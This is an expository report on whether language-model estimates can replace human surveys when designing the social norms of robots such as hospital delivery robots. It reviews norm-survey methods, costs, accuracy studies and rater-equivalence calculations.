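# Whether language models can replace human surveys in designing robot behavior

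## What a norm survey gives a robot designer

A robot that works among people has to behave in ways they find acceptable. This means following their norms, the shared expectations about what one should, may or should not do, which vary from place to place. To learn the norms somewhere, designers usually show people a situation, ask them what behavior is fitting in it, and build the answers into the robot. It is now cheaper to put the same questions to a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The figures it gives are often close to the average human answer. Since a survey serves several purposes at once, whether a model can replace it depends on which of them the designer needs.

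Hospital delivery robots are a good case because they are already in use. According to The Robot Report, Diligent Robotics has put its robot Moxi, which fetches and delivers items for nurses, into more than 25 US hospitals. In WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’: Moxi the ‘cobot’ makes the rounds at Delaware hospital*, a nurse on a cardiac unit asks the 300-pound robot whether it has a delivery for her, and it chirps in response.

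The designer of a hospital delivery robot has to decide whether it should chirp at three in the morning outside a room where a patient has just fallen asleep, whether it should go through an open door or wait, and whether it should stop to give a visitor directions while carrying medication. The answers also depend on the ward. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), an observer spent 53 hours with nursing staff in a large New England hospital, and the research team identified 78 barriers to new technology from the notes. Alarms were so frequent that staff struggled to tell them apart, so one more beep there would have a different effect from a beep in a quiet lobby. The barriers also included inconsistent policies and unit cultures, so there may be no single answer for the whole hospital. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and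 Forlizzi, 2008) had already reported such a difference within one hospital, where staff in the medical units resisted a delivery robot that the post-partum units made part of their routine.

### Norms, settings and strength

Much of the method for settling such questions comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University and his collaborators. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference rather than a norm, because many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else. Standing in line for the coffee is a norm because people both do it and demand it of others. A robot that copied whatever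 most people do would confuse preferences with norms.

This report uses "setting" for what these papers call a context, meaning a kind of place and activity with its own norms. A setting includes the room, the time of day, the event under way, who is present and the role of whoever is acting. A robot that watched a classroom and assumed the same rules applied to everyone would wrongly conclude that the teacher keeps breaking them. Norms can also change from moment to moment in the same room. A robot on a hospital ward should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself when it brings medication.

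Norm strength is how firmly people demand the behavior. It usually rises with the number of people who comply, but when customs change, people may keep demanding the behavior even as fewer of them comply.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz give several reasons to ask people about norms instead of leaving a robot to learn them by watching. When people obey a prohibition, there is no behavior for the robot to observe. Approval teaches little about ordinary duties, because nobody praises a person for standing in line. And nobody wants a robot to learn by trial and error among real people. They recommend that researchers establish a starting set of norms, which a survey helps to supply, and that the robot then add to it and revise it through instruction and observation.

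### Free listing

*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the first step. In its experiments, 119 online participants each saw pictures of four everyday scenes from a pool of eight, which included a library, a restaurant, a beach and a public restroom. A short sentence first assigned the participant a role, because a waiter and a customer face different norms in the same restaurant. Each participant then answered one of three questions for all four scenes: what are you supposed to do here, what are you allowed to do here, or what are you not allowed to do here? They typed as many answers as they could in up to 60 seconds. Two coders merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "be silent". The researchers then calculated the share of participants who gave each norm and kept the ten most common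 norms for each scene.

People listed about six norms per scene, with fewer prohibitions (4.95 on average) than prescriptions (6.37). Of the 80 leading prescriptions, 87.5% appeared for only one scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions. This is evidence against giving a robot one general list of manners, although the researchers had chosen scenes that were distinct from each other. Two wards of one hospital probably share more norms than a library and a beach do. The task also seems to elicit norms rather than general associations. When the researchers asked other people what came to mind when they saw the restaurant, only one of the ten leading prescriptions matched a leading association.

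Free listing, however, misses many norms that people know but don't write down in a minute. Even the five most common prescriptions and permissions came from only 30% to 75% of participants. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people 14 actions per scene and asked for a yes or no to each. Half the actions came from that scene's own list and half from the lists for other scenes. Participants accepted the scene's own prescriptions about 95% of the time and those from other scenes 51% of the time.

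For prohibitions the two figures were 83% and 68%, and people answered more slowly. Malle and his coauthors suggest that seeing a scene brings to mind what to do, but people tend to think of a prohibition only once somebody considers the forbidden act. This complicates robot design, because people seldom list a ban on something nobody does, and a robot's route planner may well evaluate a shortcut through a curtained bay that no nurse would think of taking.

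### Rating, and a scale of strength

A list of norms doesn't show how much each one matters, so the next step is to have people rate behaviors on a fixed scale. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), 70 people from Italy, Spain and France watched two-dimensional animations of 24 robot navigation experiments and rated them on qualities such as friendliness and unobtrusiveness. Researchers can also vary the situation. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) paired each of four home and hospital scenarios with each of three kinds of agent: a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a robot under remote human control. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) varied the robot instead, and each participant judged videos of robots that deliver supplies, lift patients, monitor vital signs or help people move.

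A seven on such a scale is hard to interpret unless people use the numbers alike. English has many words for degrees of obligation, and these can serve as a check. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle tested in four studies whether people put those words in the same order. Participants ranked 23 terms in the first study and gave ratings in later ones. In the last study, they imagined joining a new community and hearing someone call an action "barred", for instance, and rated from 1 to 11 how strongly the community wanted to encourage or deter it. Malle then kept the words that people separated clearly in both rankings and ratings.

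| Prescription | Mean strength | Prohibition | Mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

Three words for permission sit between the two columns: "permitted", which leans slightly toward encouragement, "discretionary", which is neutral, and "tolerated", which leans toward discouragement. Agreement was high, with an average correlation between one person's answers and the group's of 0.74 to 0.83 in the last study. Malle leaves open whether the steps between words are equal, so that "encouraged" exceeds "suggested" by as much as "called for" exceeds "encouraged". Anyone who averages ratings, from people or from a model, assumes something like equal steps.

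### From answers to rules

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, describe how the answers could enter a machine. They write each norm as a record with five entries:

$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

Here S is the community, C the setting, A the action, D_f the direction and strength of the demand, and P how widely people comply. Strength runs from −1 for the firmest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the firmest prescription. A designer can picture the norms as a cube of settings, actions and strengths. When the robot recognizes a patient's room, it loads the slice of norms for that setting. It treats actions without an entry as irrelevant there, so when free listing undercounts norms, the robot ignores the ones nobody wrote down.

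When norms conflict, the robot looks for the plan that minimizes the total strength of the norms it violates. Efficiency counts as another norm, and Malle and his coauthors suggest giving "be efficient" a mild strength of 0.3. If a survey puts "announce yourself before entering" at 0.8, entering silently saves a few seconds but violates a norm of strength 0.8, while stopping to announce violates one of strength 0.3, so the robot stops. If the survey had put the announcement norm at 0.2, the robot would have gone straight in. An error in a strength rating therefore does harm when it changes which of two norms the robot follows, and many errors will not.

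People from the community then correct the robot in what the designers call a norm-learning game. The robot proposes a plan for, say, taking Ms. Jones her medication, and a human teacher adds a missing norm or says that one norm matters more than another. Malle and colleagues meant the survey as a starting point, to be used alongside nursing manuals and interviews. They had not yet tested the full system when they wrote.

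### What comes out of the survey

A norm survey gives the designer a list of norms, the average rating for each, the spread of answers around each average, and a record that particular people were asked.

A designer can easily lose the spread of survey answers, because the robot's rule needs only one number. An average of 4 on a seven-point scale for "wait outside until a nurse comes" could mean that everyone on a ward answered 4, or that half answered 1 and half answered 7, and a designer should treat these two wards differently. Real answers do vary. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), people judged which object a speaker meant when a social norm favored one of them. For one norm, 58.6% of 145 votes went to the favored object, 33.1% to that object along with others, and 8.3% elsewhere.

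A norm survey also gives the designer a record that particular night nurses, patients and cleaners saw the robot's proposed behavior on a certain date and gave their views. This record would keep some of its value even if someone could have predicted every answer, because being asked can matter to people in its own right.

A language model can offer substitutes for three of the things a norm survey provides. If asked what a robot should do on a ward at night, it generates a list of behaviors. If asked how appropriate people would find a behavior, it estimates the average rating. To estimate the spread of answers, a researcher can have the model answer many times as particular kinds of people, such as a night nurse near retirement or the father of a newborn, and treat the replies of these simulated respondents as a sample. The model cannot supply a record that people were consulted, because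 it can produce a plausible answer for a night nurse without anyone consulting one.

### How close an estimate comes

Studies that compare models with people mostly report three statistics. The invented example below shows what each one measures. People rated three things a robot might do at a patient's door on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 7 (very appropriate), and two models estimated the average ratings.

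| Behavior | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces itself, then enters | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Waits outside for a nurse | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Enters silently | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between estimates and true values, ignoring direction. Model A misses by 1, 1 and 1 points and model B by 1, 2 and 0, so both have a mean absolute error of 1 point and are equally good by this measure.

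Correlation measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the human averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and adding the same amount to every estimate does not change it. Model A scores 1 because its estimates are always exactly one point too high. Model B scores 0.72 because it rates waiting above announcing. A robot that followed model B would wait in the corridor while the medication ran late. Model A's error can also do harm. If the designer rules out any action rated below 3, the extra point keeps silent entry from being ruled out.

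R-squared is the share of the variance in the human averages that the estimates account for. Its most common form is the square of the correlation, which is 1 for model A and 0.52 for model B. Some researchers instead compute it as 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the human averages from their mean. This gives 0.625 for model A and 0.375 for model B, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

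All three statistics also depend on which behaviors the researchers included. If they added a fourth, "drives into the patient's bed", and both people and model B rated it 1, model B's mean absolute error would fall to 0.75 and its squared correlation would rise to 0.73. Model B would still rank the two options the designer was choosing between in the wrong order.

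## The cost argument and the accuracy of models on everyday norms

The case for replacing a survey with a language model concerns the average ratings, and it runs as follows:

1. To choose between actions, a robot needs to know how appropriate people on average find each behavior in each setting.
2. Asking enough people about every combination of behavior and setting costs more than most robot projects can spend.
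3. A language model estimates the same averages for a small fraction of that cost.
4. The model's estimates are about as accurate as the survey's would be.
5. If two methods answer a question about equally well, a designer may use the cheaper one.
6. So a designer may use the model's estimates instead of a survey.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't address the spread of answers or the record of having consulted people. Whether models can replace surveys for estimating average answers depends on what the models' answers cost and how accurate they are, and there are figures for both.

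### What the answers cost

Suppose the designer of a hospital robot wants ratings for 40 behaviors in 10 settings, such as a patient's room at night or a crowded elevator. People may judge the same behavior differently when the robot is delivering medication, guiding a visitor or cleaning the floor, so the designer needs ratings for all three roles. That makes 40 × 10 × 3 = 1,200 items, or 60,000 ratings with 50 raters per item. Separate averages for patients, visitors and staff, with 50 raters from each group, would take 180,000.

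Prolific is an online service that researchers use to recruit and pay survey participants. Its pricing page, *What is your pricing?*, recommends paying people at least $12 an hour and lists a 42.857% fee for companies, so an hour of answers at that rate costs a company $17.14. The number of ratings per hour depends on the material. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, gives a pace of 1,000 an hour. Someone who first has to read about a ward or watch a clip of a robot will be slower, and at 30 seconds per rating would complete 120 an hour.

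Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A typical prompt for this task has about 170 words, or very roughly 250 tokens. The answer is a single number, but many models generate some reasoning first. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 used a median of 320 reasoning tokens per call on such questions. If Fable 5.2 used as many, one estimate would cost about 1.5 cents.

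| Method | 1,200 items | The same for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 raters, 30 seconds per rating | $8,571 | $25,714 |
| 50 raters, 1,000 ratings an hour | $1,029 | $3,086 |
| Fable 5.2, five estimates per item | $89 | $266 |

The model is clearly cheaper, but a company that sells robots to hospitals can afford $8,571 for a survey. The cost argument is more convincing when the designer has to repeat the survey. Both costs multiply as the designer adds countries, roles or groups of people, and each addition costs thousands of dollars with a survey and perhaps a few hundred with a model.

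The table also understates the time and money some surveys need, because Prolific supplies members of the public who have already signed up to answer questions online. Recruiting 50 night nurses from cardiac units would take much more of both. The guide to word ratings warns that participants can now use apps that fill in a model's answers for them, so some of the answers in a cheap online survey may come from models.

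### Moral judgments and the first dispute

The accuracy claim became prominent with *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which compared people's moral judgments with those of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. After conditioning the model on 16 scenarios, the researchers had it rate 464 others, taken from five published papers, on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95, and at more than 0.93 within each gender and age group they checked. They also tested whether the model had memorized the scenarios and concluded that it had not.

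The scenarios ranged from stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car, and such a wide range makes a correlation as high as 0.95 easier to reach. Dillion and colleagues called the result an anecdote and suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict, because the features that matter (an intention, some damage, a vulnerable victim) are explicit in the text. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. Dillion and colleagues concluded that models would probably never fully replace participants, though they could help researchers develop hypotheses, try out questions and check results.

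Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that none of these uses replaces anyone. Researchers try out questions, for instance, partly to find out where people misread them, and a model that reads very well is a poor guide to that. Their main objection concerns new cases. If a model gives a surprising answer about a situation for which no human data exist, either people would judge it that way or the model is wrong, and the only way to find out is to ask people.

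This objection applies with some force to robots, because many of the behaviors a designer wants to know about are ones no robot has yet performed. It applies less to unsurprising answers. Harding and colleagues accept that a model's answer can shift one's beliefs a little. That may be enough for most items when a designer is sorting through 1,200 of them, but a scientist reporting a finding about human psychology needs stronger evidence.

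They also argued that a model provides a snapshot of past opinion, while opinion keeps changing. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) compared new ratings with ratings from 50 years earlier and found that people had become less tolerant of behaviors that are loud or aggressive or take up space. Models seem to estimate such changes poorly. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the differences with two surveys carried out about twenty years apart. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of the scenarios. Guessing that every behavior had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%. Poor estimates of change don't prove that a model's estimates for today are outdated, but a designer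 can't rely on most of these models to identify which norms have changed.

### The test on 555 everyday scenarios

Moral scenarios are quite different from questions like whether a robot should chirp in a corridor. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used the new American ratings from the 50-year comparison, which cover 555 scenarios. Each scenario pairs one of 37 behaviors, such as laughing, flirting, bringing a dog or talking on the phone, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview, an elevator, a church or a bus.

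By coincidence, the study also had 555 participants. The researchers recruited them through Prolific in January 2023, roughly balancing gender, age, politics and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios (10 behaviors in each of 5 situations) from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Strimling and colleagues reported about 40 ratings per scenario. The average ratings had a median standard error of 0.32 points, a measure of how far an average would typically move with a new sample of people.

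The models got a different task, which was to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario on this scale and to estimate the average rating to two decimals, without comment. The prompt also specified that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. The researchers asked each model five times per scenario and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August.

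The estimates followed the human averages closely. R-squared was 0.89 for GPT-4.5 and ranged from 0.82 (Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.91 (GPT-5) for the newer models. To compare the model with individuals, the researchers calculated each participant's mean absolute error against the group averages and counted how many participants had a larger error than the model.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Error after rounding | People outperformed | People outperformed after rounding |
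|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded columns are fairer because people could answer only in whole numbers. Rounding reduces the models' accuracy only slightly. GPT-5 has a higher R-squared than GPT-4.5 but also a larger error, so its estimates track the differences between scenarios better but are further from the actual ratings.

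#### Different tasks for people and models

The participants rated how appropriate they found a behavior, while the models predicted what the group would say. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a person who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared norm, so each rating is an estimate of the group's standard. They also list the difference in tasks as a limitation.

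*LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post about the study, goes further and describes the game as rigged in favor of the humans, since what humans typically say determines the right answers. In one respect, though, the scoring puts them at a disadvantage. Someone who loves dogs may answer 9 while knowing that most people dislike dogs on buses, and the scoring treats that honest answer as an error. If the researchers had asked this person to guess the average, the guess would probably have been lower and more accurate. The result therefore shows that the models predict the average better than one person's own opinion does, not that they understand norms better than people do.

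The post also distinguishes between knowing a norm and being inclined to follow it. This matters for robots because a good estimate of how people feel about silent entry is useful only if the robot's planner acts on it.

#### The largest misses

An average error below one point can include some very large errors. These are five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5's answers differed most from people's.

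| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 7.77 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 |

Newer models did not make all the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right about waving to a friend, but it rated reading in class 5.74 points too low, making one of the more acceptable things a student can do seem close to forbidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.86 points too low on the same scenario. These scenarios do not look difficult, so a designer with only the model's numbers would have no obvious way to tell which ten of the 555 were badly wrong. Asking a second model is of limited help because the models' errors tend to go in the same direction.

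#### Newer models and other countries

The best evidence for newer models comes from a related survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Eriksson and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate each society's averages, using nearly the same prompt. The mean absolute errors ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. These are similar to the American figures in absolute terms but nearly twice as large relative to the scale, which spans 5 units instead of 9.

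The models also outperformed fewer respondents, with averages across the societies ranging from 46% (GPT-5.4) to 82% (Claude Opus 4.6). In the society where it did worst, GPT-5.4 outperformed 2%. The models' reasoning settings differed, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Part of the error arose because the models generally rated behaviors as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points. A designer could correct that with a little human data.

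The models' errors about differences between countries are harder to fix. Their estimates varied across societies less than half as much as the survey averages did. For a typical scenario, the estimates were only weakly related to which societies were stricter, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved the match. A company that used these models to choose norms for a robot sold in both Boston and Riyadh would get two sets that are too similar.

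### How many raters a model is worth

Outperforming every participant does not show that a model can replace a survey, even in the United States, because robot designers would use the average of many people's ratings, not one person's. It is more useful to know how large a panel the model can match. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, call this number rater equivalence, defined as the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgment performs as well as the machine's.

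The figures that Strimling and colleagues report are enough for a rough calculation. It starts with how much people differ from one another. The standard error of an average equals the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of their number, so with a standard error of 0.32 and 40 ratings the standard deviation is

$$s = 0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2.02$$

On a typical scenario, then, individual ratings scatter around the average with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

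The model's error has to be in the same units. If its errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, which gives 0.85 for GPT-4.5. Some of this is the survey's fault, because an average of 40 ratings is itself a little off. Variances of independent errors add up, so one can subtract the survey's share:

$$\sqrt{0.85^2 - 0.32^2} \approx 0.79$$

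A panel of n raters has a standard error of 2.02/√n. It matches the model when this equals 0.79:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.02}{0.79}\right)^2 \approx 6.5$$

So the model that beat all 555 people is as accurate as the average of six or seven of them. A single rater misses the true average by about 1.6 points, a panel of four by 0.8 and a panel of seven by 0.6, so quite a small panel would also beat nearly every individual.

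The count of 40 ratings per scenario is uncertain. If 555 people each rated 50 of 555 scenarios, each scenario should have 50 ratings. The original plan was to recruit 400 people, which would have given 36, so the figure of 40 may be left over from the plan. With 50 ratings, the same standard error implies that individuals differ more, and the model is as accurate as about eight raters. The table shows the equivalent number of raters for all four models under both counts, rounded to the nearest half.

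| Model | Raters, assuming 40 ratings per scenario | Raters, assuming 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Assuming normal errors overstates how many raters the models are worth. Normal errors of this size would typically produce two or three misses of more than 2.4 points among 555 scenarios, but GPT-4.5 had at least ten. Large misses add more to the standard deviation than to the mean absolute error. Counting those ten at their actual size and treating the rest as normal lowers GPT-4.5's worth from 6.5 raters to about 6, or from 8 to about 7.

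*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found a similar result on a quite different task. GPT-5 rated material that 36 people had also rated, and its ratings correlated with the group average better than those of 29 of the 36 people did, yet its rater equivalence was only about two. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the amount of human data needed to train a given algorithm to predict as well as the model does, and notes that this amount depends on the model, the prompt, the problem and the algorithm. The same caution applies to the figure of six to eight raters here, which holds for American judgments of ordinary human behavior.

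#### Why more queries don't help

Adding human raters improves an average much more than adding queries to a model, because repeated answers from the same model share the same mistake. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a yes-or-no question to which 40% of people would answer yes, but 60% of simulated respondents do. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval (the range that should contain the true value) is wide enough to include 40%. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around 60% and excludes 40%. A thousand answers would narrow it further around the wrong value.

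They address this by limiting the number of simulated answers. They take questions that people have already answered, build intervals from more and more simulated answers, and stop before the intervals miss the human results too often. For yes-or-no questions, the number at which they stop also roughly measures how many real respondents the model is equivalent to. The method needs human answers to similar questions, so it doesn't eliminate surveys altogether.

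#### Back to the price

The cost comparison should use a survey that is only as accurate as the model. Averaging fifty raters per item is much more accurate than the model, which only matches the average of seven. Seven raters for each of the 1,200 hospital items would cost $1,200 at 30 seconds per rating and $144 at the faster pace, against $89 for the model. This comparison assumes that Fable 5.2 is about as accurate as GPT-4.5 was and that ratings of robots vary as much as ratings of people. A newer model may be more accurate, and a cheaper model or one that skips the reasoning would cost less. Still, for short questions to the general public, the model's saving over an equally accurate survey can be small.

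Whether the accuracy of seven raters is enough depends on how close the alternatives are. Suppose people's true averages for two behaviors differ by 1 point on the 0 to 9 scale. If the errors are normal and independent, a model like GPT-4.5 puts the two in the wrong order about 19% of the time, compared with about 1% for a survey with 40 raters per item. With a gap of 3 points, the model is wrong in well under 1% of cases, apart from occasional large errors. A designer can reasonably ask a model whether a robot should announce itself or burst into a patient's room, but it is worth surveying more than seven people to choose between two polite ways of waiting at the door.

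## Tests in which models judge robots instead of people

All 555 scenarios that Strimling and colleagues used are about human conduct. People have written much more about how to behave in an elevator than about what a robot should do there, and many have never shared one with a robot. So the accuracy figures for human conduct hold for robots only if people judge robots by the norms they apply to each other, or if the models can also predict where the norms differ.

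### Whether people apply the same norms to machines

People mostly seem to apply the same norms to machines as to people, but not always as strongly. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate 11 ways of splitting £10 with someone else, from keeping it all to giving it all away. Half the participants judged a person making the split, and half judged a language model that a person had asked to decide for them. Participants could earn a bonus by picking the answer that most others would give, so they were estimating the group's view, as the models did in the study by Strimling and colleagues.

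People rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice for both humans and models. But they rated every split that gave away £7 or less, including the equal one, as less appropriate from a model than from a person. The largest gap was about a third of one step on the four-point scale. In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, the other player could reject the offer. People did not object to a model rejecting an unfair offer on someone's behalf, so what they expect of a machine also depends on its role. A designer could have used the human norm here to find the best action, but using it to predict which actions people will tolerate from a machine would have been slightly too lenient.

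Splitting money is very different from delivering medication, but people also distinguish between humans and machines in other settings. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults about relationships in which one party was either a human or an imagined superintelligent AI. Participants often resisted applying norms of care and romance to the AI, and thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), people found it more acceptable for a human to express emotion by touching a robot than for a robot to do so by touching a human. This is a problem for a care robot whose norms come from descriptions of how nurses comfort patients.

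Opinions about robots may also be less stable than opinions about people. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSocialBench*, gave 100 people written scenes of a companion robot at home and asked them to choose what it should do first from about ten feasible actions. Each person saw one scene twice. Of the 99 people with usable answers, 56 chose a different action the second time, so one person's answer is weak evidence of what that person wants from a robot. This doesn't prove that people are less sure about robots than about each other, because some participants were probably not paying attention and Xu and colleagues did not run the same check with human characters.

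### Three robot studies rerun on GPT-4

The most direct test of models on robot behavior is *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024). Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues gave five language models the questions from three existing studies, which had 186, 126 and 239 participants. The OpenAI fees came to about $15.

In the first study, people watched 16 videos of a robot in situations such as making an error, failing at a task or breaking a social norm. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the robot should apologize, explain why it did that, say what is happening, say what it will do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. The models read descriptions of the videos instead. Wachowiak and colleagues compared the answers using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only how similarly two sets of ratings order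 the items. GPT-4 averaged 0.82 across the six responses, and the next best model, GPT-3.5, averaged 0.54. GPT-4 could not have memorized the human ratings because nobody had published them yet.

In the second study, participants rated how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviors were, such as a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a big present. GPT-4's average correlation with their ratings was 0.83, and it fell only to 0.81 when the researchers reworded the descriptions.

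This second result shows only that GPT-4 does well where human norms carry over to robots, because people judge the behaviors tested much the same way whether a human or a robot performs them. The third study covered behaviors that people judge differently depending on who performs them, and the models had to reproduce the difference. GPT-4's correlation was 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprisingness. The 0.20 should worry a designer most, because desirability is the closest of the three to appropriateness. Differences are hard to predict, since each one contains the errors of two ratings, but a simpler problem was that the models tended to give a behavior the same score whoever performed it.

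A working robot also has to recognize the situation before it can apply a norm. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave transcripts of the dialogue and frames from the videos to a version of GPT-4, the average correlation in the first study fell from 0.82 to 0.57. The model described only half of the videos correctly. In one it got wrong, the robot drove so close to two people that they had to step back, and the model missed the violation. It saw one frame every three seconds, which probably made clumsy or slow movements harder to recognize.

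### Lying to a patient and losing to a child

*What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) asked 82 people and six models from 2023 whether a robot should deceive someone while helping an older adult sort pills, teaching a child to swim, or playing a game with an older adult or a child. Where a lie could cause serious harm, most people opposed it. The models' answers did too, except for one from GPT-3.5 and some refusals. In the games, people were more willing to let the robot play badly so that the other player could win, but most of the models answered that it should play fairly.

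Unlike the other models, GPT-4 departed from the majority only twice, both times by recommending that the robot lose on purpose after a child made a poor move. Of the 82 respondents, 54% opposed this when the child was calm and 52% when the child was frustrated. A new sample could easily have produced the opposite majority, so it's hard to count these as errors. The models' reasons matched people's less well. Many people said that losing on purpose to an older adult is always fine because it lets the person have fun and the stakes are low, but no model gave that reasoning. Each model answered each question only once, so repeating the test might have changed some of the results.

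### Newer models

A brief search found no rerun of Wachowiak and colleagues' three studies with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether current models still miss the differences between human and robot actors. Newer tests cover other questions, and some of the results are good.

Xu and colleagues, who all work at the company Xdream Robotics, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol answer each of 210 scenes under 16 different personality descriptions, and took its most common choice for each scene. This matched a given person's first choice 41.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for picking at random. People disagreed so much that always picking the most popular human answer would have matched only 49.1% of the time, the highest rate possible with one answer per scene. The model therefore closed almost four-fifths of the gap between random picking and that maximum. It chose something the person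 had marked as inappropriate 11.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% for random picking.

A model can also agree with people often while giving the same kind of answer to every question. In *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making* (Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people read about household robots that had picked up private information and chose what the robot should do next. Six of the ten models gave the more private answer to every yes-or-no question, so they matched the 87% of people's answers that were also the more private ones. On questions with three or more options, nine of the models agreed with people only about half the time. Their ratings of how sensitive each situation was differed from people's by 2.7 to 3.4 points on a 10-point scale, partly because the comparison used individual answers and people disagreed with each other. Showing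 a model one example of the same person's choices raised agreement on the multiple-option questions by 12 percentage points on average.

Sometimes researchers have no survey about robots to compare the models with. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, had four models decide whom a robot should help first, for instance three residents with dementia or one. To check whether the answers followed national differences, they used a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The models' answers followed those differences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. How well this result applies to robots depends on whether a country's views on fatal crashes resemble its views on who gets help first. Ng and Kasneci assume a resemblance only in how countries rank relative to one another.

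Video remained difficult in a test from late 2025. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, one expert judged a model's descriptions correct for 65 of 108 clips in which people's gaze was the main cue. The researchers still considered the robot actions the model chose good, which is possible because different readings of a glance can lead to the same sensible action.

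### Can the robot tell how it went?

Designers might also hope to replace the follow-up survey by having the robot estimate how people felt about talking to it. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, using transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, filled in a questionnaire from the robot's point of view. Their ratings of how much each person enjoyed the conversation correlated with the person's own rating at 0.46 to 0.72. To measure comfort, the original questionnaire had asked people whether talking to the robot felt strange, and the models' comfort ratings correlated with those answers at −0.44 to −0.67.

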